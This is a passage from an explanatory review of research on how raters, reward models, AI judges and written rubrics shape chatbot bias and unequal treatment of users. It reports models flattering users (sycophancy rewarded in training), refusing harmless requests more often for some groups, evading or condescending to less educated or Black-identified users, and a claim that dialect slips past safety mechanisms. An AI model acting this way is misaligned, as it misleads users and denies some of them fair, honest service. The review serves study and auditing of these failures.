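Recruiting more varied raters helps only if some groups of people don't prefer confident and agreeable answers. Otherwise, developers need an independent way to check whether answers are true.

Indirect evidence suggests that raters widely share a preference for confident answers. All five of Fein and colleagues' reward models penalised doubt, though three came from the same training process and nobody compared groups of raters. What counts as doubt may also depend on language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 59% of the expressions of certainty or doubt in GPT-4o's Japanese answers were hedges, while emphatic expressions made up 80% in Mandarin and 53% in German. These figures describe the model's writing, not raters' preferences. But if a hedge is ordinary politeness in Japanese, Japanese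 raters may not penalise it as others do, and a reward model trained mostly on English comparisons could wrongly score it as doubt.

The results for agreement are more mixed. When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer had a net advantage of 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3 in HH-RLHF, but a disadvantage of 2 in Community Alignment. Community Alignment has raters from five countries, so this could be a group difference, but it could equally come from the task. Chatbot Arena's raters are users voting on answers in their own conversations, whereas HH-RLHF's are crowd workers who judge as if they had written the request. Perhaps most people, whatever their group, like to hear that they are right and are stricter when the claim is somebody else's. The answers also came from different models, which could have contributed to the difference.

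Zhao and colleagues' steered models differed in sycophancy between political groups, but the models had learned from each group's survey opinions, not from its members' choices between answers. A direct test would give the same pairs of answers to raters from several groups, some of whom share the user's mistaken belief. For half the raters, the researchers would delete the user's opinion from the prompt. If those raters showed no preference for the answer that agrees with the user, developers could reduce the preference by hiding users' opinions from raters, without changing who the raters are.

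## Unequal treatment of users and how to trace it to raters

A chatbot can treat two people who ask the same question unequally by giving one a less accurate or less useful answer (unequal quality), refusing to answer one (unequal refusal), or showing one more offensive or dangerous material (unequal exposure). These can trade off against each other, as the fairness measures for Amsterdam's welfare model did. For example, a chatbot that refuses one group's borderline questions more often also shows that group less harmful content.

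### Education, English and country of origin

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams. They put a short biography of the user before each question, varying the person's education, command of English and country. None of the three models is still current.

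On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers than when the prompt had no biography. The gaps were smaller on the science questions, where GPT-4's accuracy for less educated users did not drop significantly. Country made little difference for highly educated users, except that Claude did worse for Iranians.

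Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The other two models refused no more often than usual. Since a refusal counts as incorrect, this gap alone could lower Claude's measured accuracy by up to seven percentage points, so refusals may account for some of the unequal quality. The researchers also judged 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users in these cases to be condescending or mocking, compared with less than 1% of its replies to highly educated users.

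Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters may be partly responsible, because people who know little about a subject tend to reward answers that confirm their mistaken beliefs. But that would make a model less accurate for everyone, unless raters make these mistakes mainly on prompts from users like themselves. This could happen when chatbot users rate answers in their own conversations, but is less likely when contractors rate answers to other people's prompts. Pretraining could also be the cause, since a model that has learned to continue text plausibly may be more likely to give a wrong answer after a biography that suggests little schooling. The researchers tested neither explanation. They also acknowledge that a language model wrote most of the biographies and probably caricatured the people in them.

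### Dialect

A model can react to who a user seems to be, even if the user hasn't said. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed language models a text in African American English (AAE) or standard English and asked what its author was like. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), describes tests of 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-4 chose words such as "intelligent" and "ambitious" when the prompt mentioned African Americans openly, but "suspicious" and "aggressive" when dialect was the only cue. In hypothetical trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of AAE writers and 62.1% of standard English writers.

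Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, object to the paired texts used in this work. The crowd workers who translated AAE tweets into standard English were also told to correct punctuation, write out acronyms and remove emoticons. Many also dropped swear words, so the AAE tweet contained more swearing in over 10% of pairs. Some of the models' harshness may therefore be a reaction to informality, but probably not all of it, because Hofmann and colleagues found that single grammatical features of AAE, such as leaving out "is", were enough to trigger the stereotypes.

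Harvey and colleagues tested how well a chatbot serves users, which is different from how it judges writers. Rufus, Amazon's customer service chatbot, gave lower-quality answers to prompts in minority dialects of English, and typing errors made the difference larger.

Newer models still react to dialect, but in different ways. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open models all favoured standard English continuations of AAE text. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), models still stereotyped African Americans' upbringing, but in very positive language. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) found negative associations in every model they tested. These were stronger when the prompt called someone a dialect speaker than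 when it merely contained dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found the reverse pattern, possibly because developers have worked harder to suppress open prejudice about race than about speakers of German dialects.

### Stating an identity or writing in dialect

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the effects of stated identity and dialect in one experiment. They asked two open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 VL 8B, to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion or politics, and collected over 24,000 responses. In some conditions, the user said he was Black, white or Singaporean. In others, he stated no identity and wrote the instruction in African American English (AAE), Singlish (a variety of English spoken in Singapore) or standard English.

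Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was white. However, only 38 of its 1,743 refusals were outright. The others were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and they were distributed as follows:

| Condition | Evasive replies, out of about 2,200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stated Black identity | 630 | 29% |
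| Stated white or Singaporean identity (average of the two) | 424 | 19% |
| Instruction in AAE, no stated identity | 116 | 5% |
| Instruction in Singlish, no stated identity | 16 | 1% |
| Instruction in standard English, no stated identity | 95 | 4% |

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect lets users bypass safety mechanisms that respond to explicit identity words, but the counts only partly support this. Users who wrote in AAE met far fewer evasions than users who stated a Black identity, but slightly more than users who wrote in standard English and stated no identity. For AAE, the drop seems to come from leaving out the identity statement rather than from the dialect. Only Singlish had a lower evasion rate than standard English with no stated identity.

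It is also unclear whether a safety mechanism was involved. The researchers ran the models on their own computers to avoid hidden moderation filters, so none could have blocked the requests. Some evasions may have occurred because the prompt, half a sentence after a personal introduction, didn't make clear what the user wanted. But that wouldn't explain why the model evaded more often when users said they were Black than when they said they were white, since the two prompts differed by a single word. This difference is the study's best evidence of unequal refusal, although it comes from one model.

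To measure exposure, the researchers used a classifier that scores how negatively a text portrays people, from 0 to 1, and subtracted the score of the original Wikipedia passage. The difference was 0.006 higher for AAE than for standard English, and 0.016 higher for Singlish. When users stated their identities, Black and Singaporean users received slightly less negative text than white users. These effects are very small, and less sanitised text is not necessarily harmful. For example, when asked about a former US congressman, the models gave dialect users the better answer, that he had been convicted and gone to prison. Users who had stated a Black or Singaporean identity mostly got vague answers about legal trouble or campaign funds.

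The comparison also leaves out every request that Gemma refused. If it refused the most controversial requests more often when users stated an identity, the remaining answers to those users would look milder for that reason alone. The dialect prompts were synthetic, so native speakers might get different results.

### False refusals with personas

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured false refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests, in 16 open models with 15 personas, such as "a Muslim person" or "a physically-disabled person". The tasks were to rate texts for offensiveness or politeness and to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

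Averaged over the models, the false refusal rate was 14.7% for offensiveness, 5.6% for politeness and 1.4% for the logical task. The rate varied widely between models. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the offensiveness requests, while Llama 3.2 3B refused only 0.1%. The choice of model affected the rate most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt. Among the personas, "a Black person" produced the most refusals on average (14.7%), followed by "a White person" (12.3%), while "an able-bodied person" produced 4.2%. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused less than their predecessors, but Google's Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma.

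Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research overestimated the effect of personas. Their study also provides little evidence about how models treat users, because they asked models how a certain kind of person would label a text. A model that declines to guess what a Black person finds offensive may be avoiding a stereotype. This would explain the high refusal rate for white personas better than hostility towards a minority would.

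### Companion chatbots

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited real conversations instead of test prompts. They analysed about 47,000 turns between users and GPT-4.1 or two companion chatbots, Character.AI and Replika. A language model sorted each user message by the vulnerability it expressed, such as distress about an outside event, and each reply by type, such as advice or a follow-up question. The team then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to each type of message.

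When users described distress about outside events, GPT-4.1 was 27 percentage points less likely to ask follow-up questions of those with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness than of other users. When the distress came from within, Replika was 26 points more likely to ask these high-risk users questions. Replika also gave more advice to users who were strongly attached to it. GPT-4.1 agreed with women's stated beliefs more often than with men's.

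The researchers call all of these group differences exploratory. The data covered 110 users of GPT-4.1, 47 of Character.AI and 45 of Replika, and the team tested 518 comparisons. Five effects survived the strictest correction for multiple testing, and all five concerned the topic of the conversation rather than the user. Character.AI, for example, gave less advice in personal conversations than in conversations about coding. People at high risk may also write different messages from other users, even within the same category of message. The audit is therefore weak evidence that companion chatbots discriminate between groups of users.

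### What would point to the raters

A difference in treatment could come from raters, from the pretraining text, from a filter around the model or from a policy that the developer wrote. It could also be a product of the way researchers signal identity in a test. Researchers have used four designs that help to separate these causes:

| Design | What it can establish | Rival causes that remain |
|---|---|---|
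| Change only the group of raters | Whether the choice of raters changes the model | Chance differences between samples of raters or training runs |
| Plant a known bias in the training data | Whether training can pass on or enlarge such a bias | For an existing chatbot, all of them, since its own raters may not have had the bias |
| Test the model before and after preference training | Whether that step changed the behaviour | Written policies, the choice of prompts and answers, preferences generated by AI |
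| Change only the user's identity in the prompt | Whether the finished model reacts to the cue | Pretraining text, filters, written policies, the persona method itself |

### Changing the raters

Researchers who train identical models on different groups' ratings, as Ali and colleagues did, need several training runs to rule out chance differences, which can be large. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ten small models that differed only in the random numbers used in pretraining. The models' overall stereotyping scores varied by 3.9 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4.

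Ali and colleagues compared the models' answers, not how each model treated different users. To trace unequal treatment to raters, an experiment has to vary the raters and the users together. Let a(R, u) be the accuracy that users of group u receive from a model trained on ratings by group R. The raters' contribution to the gap between two groups of users is

$$\big[a(R_1,u_1)-a(R_1,u_2)\big]-\big[a(R_2,u_1)-a(R_2,u_2)\big]$$

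Suppose a model trained on ratings from fluent English speakers is right 80% of the time for fluent users and 70% for less fluent ones. The same model trained on ratings from less fluent speakers is right 79% of the time for fluent users and 75% for less fluent ones. The gap shrinks from ten points to four, so the change of raters accounts for six points. The remaining four could come from pretraining or from a bias that both groups of raters share, which comparing the two groups cannot detect.

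### Planting a bias

When researchers plant a bias, as Ferrara and colleagues did by simulating votes that favoured certain names, they know the cause and can trace its effects. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with opinions in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. They built 11 training sets, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained three base models on them using example answers, DPO, reinforcement learning or a combination.

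On rewordings of the questions used in training, every model sided with the larger group more often than that group's share of the data, amplifying the imbalance. On new questions, the models shifted in the same direction, but less. The amplification mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Since the researchers controlled the mixture, this is strong evidence that an imbalance in post-training data can cause a larger one in a model's answers. But the data were majority answers from surveys, so no rater chose between two chatbot answers.

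Two further results make it harder to trace a bias in an existing chatbot. When a model already favoured one group, DPO on perfectly balanced data left most of that preference in place, so an auditor who examined only the latest, balanced set of ratings could miss the source. Preferences also passed from one model to another trained on its answers, even though the training data contained no explicit opinion questions. A chatbot could therefore inherit the leanings of raters who worked for a different company.

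### Before and after preference training

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version Meta had trained to be a safe assistant. When asked directly whether "black" went with negative words, guilt or weapons, the base model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time and the assistant 8.1%. But when the models had to pair "black" and "white" with such words themselves, the base model gave "black" the negative one 64.1% of the time and the assistant 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral.

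Sun and colleagues argue that the assistant fails to recognise race in the pairing task, so its safety training has no effect there. Inserting the internal pattern for race into a smaller version of the model lowered the rate of biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%, which supports this explanation. But their other tests suggest that part of the bias concerns colours rather than people. The large model's rate was 93.6% when the prompt explicitly referred to colours. With first names typical of Black and white Americans, it was 38.5%, so the model linked the Black names with negative words less often than chance.

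Other comparisons gave mixed results. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) replayed real requests with different user names and used a language model to check the answers for harmful stereotypes. Across four models and several tasks, these biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning than before. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The newer model's open stereotypes about African Americans were much more favourable, but its reactions to dialect did not change significantly.

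Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 saved versions of models, many of them from successive stages of training. They mainly measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. In a small OLMo 2 model, this tendency arose within the first 7% of pretraining and changed little afterwards. It was also stronger for words that often occurred together in the training text. This supports the pretraining explanation for stereotypes of this kind, but doesn't establish whether it holds for refusals or quality of service, which depend much more on how a model has learned to behave as an assistant.

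Some gaps in service arise between pretraining and preference training. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) tested how well models understood conversations in American, Indian and Nigerian English. The base models did about equally badly on all three. Before any rater had compared two answers, training one of the models, Mistral, on example answers raised its accuracy by 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian.

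Even a change that appears during preference training may not come from human raters. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a model's leaning towards harmless options through the published training stages of OLMo 3. The leaning appeared in the chat version at the preference-training stage (DPO), but never in the reasoning version, which went through the same stages. The chat version was trained on pairs of chat answers, and the reasoning version on pairs that ranked a strong model's reasoning above a weak model's. The content of the pairs therefore seems to have mattered more than the training method. Ranking answers by which model wrote them also requires no human judgement, so an auditor has to find out who or what chose the preferred answers.

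### Changing only the user's identity

This is the cheapest design, and most studies of unequal treatment use it, but the results depend on the cue to the user's identity. Eloundou and colleagues changed only the name that ChatGPT had stored for the user and found no significant difference in accuracy or other quality measures between genders or races. A name is a weaker signal than the biographies Poole-Dayan and colleagues used, but much closer to the information a chatbot normally has about a user. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and a Llama model never refused a request for career advice, whatever identity the prompt stated, although the tone of the answers varied. With only 30 prompts per identity, some of that variation may be due to chance.

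Part of the measured effect can come from how the persona prompt is worded. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) had models speak as members of various groups and found less stereotyped language when the prompt used a person's name and an interview format than when it stated the group outright. A large effect from an explicit label may therefore overstate how differently a model treats users who never mention their group.

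Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real conversations from PRISM, whose participants had reported their demographics, instead of invented personas. They placed each conversation before a question whose answer should not depend on the user, such as whether a symptom calls for a doctor. In some subject areas, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 gave significantly different answers to Black and white users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. For the same qualifications, the models recommended lower starting salaries to non-white users than to white users, and higher salaries to women than to men.

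The consistent shifts between groups were small, though. For yes-or-no questions, they were at most around 0.1 in log-odds for race and gender, which would move a probability from 50% to 52.5%. The researchers had also picked the medical and legal questions on which the models were least certain, where a slight influence can change the answer. And because PRISM participants chose their own topics, the models may have reacted to those topics or to earlier chatbot replies, as well as to how people wrote. Invented personas hold such differences constant, but they can be caricatures, which using real conversations avoids.

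### What an outside auditor would need

Each rival cause calls for its own kind of data:

| Data | What it would help to settle | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater's choices, under an anonymous number, with the rater's characteristics | Whether groups of raters rewarded different answers | Public in PRISM, which academic researchers collected |
| The prompts and answers that raters compared | Whether raters saw signs of the user's identity | Public in PRISM; OLMo 3's developers also publish their preference pairs |
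| Rating guidelines and safety policies | Whether raters were following the client's rules | Companion platforms rarely disclose safety policies, according to Chu and colleagues |
| Versions of the model from before and after each training step | When the difference arose | Public for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 |
| The pretraining text | Whether the text already contained the association | Public for OLMo 2 and Pythia, another open model |
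| Real conversations, with users' characteristics | Whether differences in tests also affect real users | OpenAI keeps the chats in its study private; Chu and colleagues relied on study participants and donated transcripts |

The public data comes from different systems, so an auditor can study raters with PRISM and training steps with OLMo, but can't combine the two to trace how one group's ratings affect the way a particular chatbot treats its users. Privacy is an obstacle to sharing conversations, and Eloundou and colleagues say it prevents outsiders from directly reproducing their results. But they published their method and explained how OpenAI's models receive stored information about a user, so that others can run similar tests with public prompts.

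Guidelines and earlier versions of a model contain no users' messages, so privacy is less of an obstacle to publishing them. Without them, outside auditors often have only what Harvey and colleagues call black-box access, meaning they can send a chatbot prompts and read its replies. That was enough to show that Rufus served some dialect speakers worse, but it can't show whether Amazon's raters, its filters or the underlying language model were responsible.

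## Changing or replacing the raters

Outside auditors can rarely tell whether raters caused a chatbot's bias, but a developer can change the raters, or the questions they answer, and measure the result. Some developers replace the raters with a language model or write down the principles that ratings should follow.

### Better human rating

Each change to human rating repairs a different fault:

| Change | What it can repair | Cost in money | Cost in raters' privacy |
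|---|---|---|---|
| Broader recruitment | Missing viewpoints and missing context | High for small groups | Raters disclose which groups they belong to |
| Clearer instructions | Different readings of the same word | Time to write and learn the rules | Little or none |
| Finer scale | Lost information about the strength of a preference | Slightly more time per item | Little or none |
| "No opinion" option | Forced guesses | Extra ratings to replace the blanks | Little or none |
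| Repeated items | Unstable answers, once the developer spots them | About 5% if 5% of items are repeated | A number for each rater |
| Records of who rated what | Careless or dominant raters, once the developer spots them | Low | High if the records include personal details |

Recruiting a broader range of raters helps where groups disagree or where outsiders lack context, as with reclaimed slurs, but it can't remove a preference that every group shares. The cost depends on how the developer recruits. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) reports pay of about 17 to 20 dollars an hour for a rater who scored answers with a rubric. At 18 dollars an hour and 30 seconds per rating, each rating costs 15 cents in wages. Suppose a developer wants five ratings of each of 1,000 comments from a group that makes up 10% of the population. Recruiting at random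 takes about 50 ratings per comment, or 7,500 dollars in total. Recruiting five members of the group and five other people for each comment costs 1,500 dollars.

With ten ratings per comment, a dataset can reveal an average gap between groups of raters if enough different people take part, but not a gap on a single comment. If ratings of the same comment have a standard deviation of 1 point, about 190 raters from each group are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.29 points (the POPQUORN estimate for Black and white raters), which would cost roughly 56 dollars per comment.

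Raters' recorded demographics may also be false. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for rating platforms such as Outlier and CrowdGen. Outlier pays the customary rate in a worker's country, so a European account is worth buying. The account's profile then describes the seller rather than the person doing the rating.

Clearer instructions reduce misunderstandings but also replace raters' views with the client's, as in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. They may also burden raters, since the Communications Workers of America lists unpaid training time and unclear evaluation metrics among data workers' complaints.

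A finer scale shows how strongly a rater prefers an answer, but people use scales differently, so one person's 90 can mean the same as another's 70. Subtracting each rater's average score corrects for this but also removes real differences in strictness. If one group finds most comments more offensive than another group does, the corrected data will no longer show it.

A "no opinion" option matters most when raters without a view lean the same way. Suppose 70 of 100 raters have a view and split evenly between a long answer and a short one, while the other 30 have none and choose the long one by 24 to 6. The long answer gets 59% of the votes if everyone has to choose, but 50% if those 30 abstain. To collect as many choices as before, the developer then has to buy 43% more ratings. Some raters who do have a view will also choose "no opinion" to save time, and if one group does so more often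 than others, it loses influence.

Showing raters the same item more than once reveals inconsistent answers, but not prejudices that raters apply consistently. To compare the answers, a developer needs to know which ratings came from the same person, which takes only a random ID number for each rater. Studying differences between groups of raters takes more personal data. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) used a toxicity dataset that records eight details about each rater, including LGBTQ status, political affiliation, race and the importance of religion.

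A few broad details can identify a rater. In the data that Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) analysed in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, gender, age, race and education allow 144 combinations, but only 251 people rated offensiveness, an average of 1.7 per combination. Anyone who knows that a colleague took part might therefore be able to find all of that colleague's ratings. Keeping personal details separate from the ratings and publishing only broad groups reduces this risk, but also limits what outsiders can check.

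### Raters who use AI

Developers who pay for human judgement may get AI output instead. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors working on OpenAI's models. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. One admitted using AI and shared what looked like a termination letter questioning the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which says that its contracts prohibit using AI in this way and that it removes anyone it confirms has done so. A few anonymous accounts can't show how common this is.

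Some contractors review the work of others and look for signs of AI, such as repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work. Internal rules forbid them to use AI detectors, on the grounds that these are unreliable. The reviewers' judgement is a trust assessment and can also be wrong. If 5% of contractors use AI, and reviewers suspect 80% of those and 5% of the rest, then 54% of those suspected did not use AI.

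A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Such choices dilute any preference the other raters share. If 73% of attentive raters prefer the longer answer, the recorded share falls to 71% when one rating in ten is random and to 68% when one in ten is reversed. Ratings copied from a chatbot instead add the chatbot's own preference. If it picks the longer answer 90% of the time and supplies one rating in five, the share rises to 76%. Showing raters the same item twice may not catch this, because a chatbot can be more consistent than a person.

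By contrast, a study by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, found that chatbots had not yet infiltrated online survey data, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). However, the study used participants whose earlier answers Prolific had judged reliable. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots could infiltrate surveys, pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outside researchers test its authenticity checker.

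### Language models as judges

Other developers openly replace raters with AI. WIRED's 2025 reporting, as quoted by Slashdot, suggests that the contractor GlobalLogic was using human raters' work to train a Google system that could take over their jobs.

To use a language model as a judge, a developer gives it a text, a question and a list of possible ratings, such as A for "not offensive at all" to E for "very offensive". The model writes its choice, or a program reads the probability the model gives to each letter. The model can also compare two answers, and its choices can train a reward model just as human choices would.

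An AI judge can inherit human bias from its pretraining text and from the ratings used to turn it into an assistant. If the people who gave those ratings liked confident answers, the judge may also reward confidence and pass that preference on to the next model without new human input.

Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, had nine models, including GPT-4 and several small open ones, rate comments and emails from POPQUORN for offensiveness and politeness. On both measures, the models' ratings were closer to the average ratings of white participants than to those of Black or Asian participants. Their offensiveness ratings were about equally close to women's and men's, but most models' politeness ratings were closer to women's.

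Part of the racial gap comes from sample size, since POPQUORN has roughly six white ratings of each comment but only one Black rating. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, and a judge always gives the true average of whichever group it is compared with. On average, it will miss the mean of six raters by about 0.33 points and a single person's rating by about 0.80, so it would look almost half a point closer to white raters.

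Occhipinti and colleagues checked for this by matching the number of raters in each group. They tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on offensiveness, politeness and how intimate a tweet is. They compared each model's probabilities with each group's spread of ratings, using the measure that Elle applied to reward models. Assistant models scored 0.047 higher on average for white than for Black raters, which equals moving 19% of the probability by one step on the five-point scale. Matching the numbers shrank the gaps, but the assistant models were still closest to white raters. The lean toward white raters therefore seems real but smaller than in the raw comparison. However, both studies rely on POPQUORN for offensiveness and politeness, so they are not independent.

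### Asking a model to rate as a given group

An obvious fix is to tell the AI judge whose view to take, but this can understate disagreement within that group. In one example from Occhipinti and colleagues, a Reddit comment complained about old politicians telling women what to do with their bodies. Of four women who rated it, two called it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one called it very offensive. Told to answer as a woman, Llama 70B gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%, although only half of the women had chosen that rating.

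The next table compares how far a group's average rating really differs from everyone's with how far naming the group moved the assistant models, in points on the five-point scale:

| Group | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: model's shift | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: model's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 | +0.11 | +0.01 |
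| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 | −0.11 | +0.12 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.08 |

On politeness, only 5 of 11 profiles shifted the judges' ratings in the direction the group actually differs, about what chance would give. Some of these differences are too close to zero for their direction to mean much, but the Asian profile shifted the ratings the wrong way on one of the larger ones. Profiles still tended to improve the match, because the judges' ratings had been too low on average and the profiles raised them.

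Naming a group did more harm on offensiveness. Telling assistant models to answer as a Black rater lowered their match with Black raters by 0.074, and "a Black woman" lowered it by 0.087. The 0.074 drop is nearly as large as the whole upward shift, 0.080 on the same scale. This suggests that the models had already rated the comments at least as offensive as Black raters did, and that the profile moved their ratings further from those of Black raters.

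Base models, which have had no training as assistants, improved for every group when given that group's profile. The researchers therefore suspect that instruction tuning caused the problem. Their comparison covers every step between the base model and the finished assistant, so it can't show whether example answers, human preferences or safety training was responsible.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues prompted five open models with profiles of the raters, trying every combination of the demographic details in five datasets. They measured agreement with individual human labels by a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Profiles helped most with toxicity, where Mistral's kappa rose from 0.276 without a profile to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's LGBTQ status and political affiliation. Four of the five models did best on politeness with no profile, and adding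 race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252.

They conclude that one to three details work best and that a full profile makes agreement worse. The way they chose the best profiles exaggerates this. Eight details allow 92 combinations of one to three but only one full profile, so the smaller profiles had many more chances to score well by luck. Luck can't be the whole explanation, because there are 70 combinations of four details, more than for any other number, and four was not usually the best. There were also exceptions, such as Llama, which improved at recognising emotions only with four or five details.

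Neither study supports using a prompted model to replace a missing group of raters. Occhipinti and colleagues state that prompting is no substitute for recruiting people from that group.

### Testing whether a model can stand in for people

An LLM judge may still be good enough for a particular job. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a way to test whether it is in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test requires at least three human raters and between 50 and 100 items rated by both the humans and the model.

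The test leaves out one rater at a time and compares how well the model and that rater agree with the remaining raters. For example, two raters and the model might call a comment offensive while a third rater calls it harmless. The model wins when the third rater is left out, because it matches both remaining raters and the third rater matches neither. When either of the first two is left out, the model and that rater do equally well, and the tie counts for both.

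Across all items, this gives the share on which the model did at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the model. The model beats the rater if its share is significantly above the rater's share minus a margin, which allows for the model being cheaper and faster. If the rater's share is 80% and the margin is 10 percentage points, the model's share has to be significantly above 70%. The model passes the test if it beats at least half of the raters.

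The researchers tried six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets. On nine datasets, at least one combination of model and method passed. Because this allowed up to 24 attempts per dataset, a developer who chooses a combination this way should confirm that it also passes on new items.

The test measures agreement with the chosen raters, whatever their biases. In the example of the reclaimed slur, with four outsiders and one insider, a model that always gives the outsiders' label ties with each of them and beats the insider every time, so it passes easily. If all the raters favoured long answers, a model with the same bias would pass too. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version that takes account of minority opinions in subjective tasks, but it can only protect minorities who are among the raters. A sample of 100 items may also contain very few about any one group.

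### Written principles and rubrics

A developer can write down what "better" means instead of leaving raters or judges to decide. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, for instance, sets out how the model should behave. A second model can then apply such principles when it ranks answers. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) examines what the resulting reward contains.

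They used Claude to turn the constitution into a rubric of 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or helping with a harmful act, and kept the 89 most relevant to their tests. Three open models each scored a set of answers on these criteria and separately ranked the same answers according to the constitution. The team then fitted a reward that predicts the rankings from the scores:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(x,y)$$

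Here s_k is the answer's score on criterion k, and w_k is that criterion's weight. People can see what this model rewards, which they can't do with an ordinary reward model.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the sycophancy weight fitted to Google's Gemma 3's rankings was positive, so answers that were more sycophantic received a higher reward. The weight was near zero for Qwen 3 and negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. A written principle therefore does not guarantee the intended reward. Gemma's result doesn't prove that sycophancy itself raised an answer's ranking, because sycophantic answers may have had some other favoured quality that none of the 89 criteria captured.

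Rewarding sycophancy can make a flattering answer score higher than a more helpful, honest one. In an invented example, helpfulness has a weight of 0.8 and sycophancy a weight of 0.3. A flattering answer that scores 3 for helpfulness and 2 for sycophancy gets a reward of 3.0, while an honest answer that scores 3.5 and 0 gets 2.8. With the sycophancy weight at zero, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 2.8 to 2.4.

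The team's main fix was to penalise sycophancy more and more strongly. They trained the models on the answers with the highest reward, then asked the models to rate a text that the user claimed to like or dislike. A stronger penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models, even for kinds of text left out of training.

A second version constrained the signs of the weights so that good behaviour could never lower the reward and bad behaviour could never raise it. The results were similar. When the rankings favour a positive weight for sycophancy, this constraint will usually set that weight to zero. The reward then no longer encourages sycophancy directly, but a penalty is still needed to discourage it.

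A rubric can also keep out a bias that its criteria cannot represent. The researchers planted gender stereotypes in preference labels for job recommendations. Ordinary reward models passed the stereotypes on to the language model, while rubric-based ones passed on very little of them. The rubric had a criterion for treating men and women differently, but none for which of them should get which job. The same restriction will exclude legitimate considerations that the rubric's writers forgot. The experiments also involved selecting from fixed sets of answers, so they do not show what happens when a model can search for new ways to score well. Lamparth and colleagues found that one bias can replace another in that setting.

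Critics can object that principles only move the choice of values from many raters to the few people who write them. By changing the weights on liberal and conservative arguments, Gaebler and colleagues moved models across a political range about as wide as that of the existing models they compared, which shows how much power those few people have. The researchers accept that neither constitutions nor preference data settle whose values a model should follow, but they argue that explicit choices are easier to inspect and revise than preferences implicit in thousands of comparisons.

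Publishing the principles helps, but it is not enough. Under the same constitution, the weight for sycophancy was positive, near zero or negative, depending on which model applied it. Outsiders would also need the rubric, the weights and the judge's scores to see which values the training rewarded. Even then, being able to inspect those values would not give the people affected a say in choosing them.

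### Labelling under the EU AI Act

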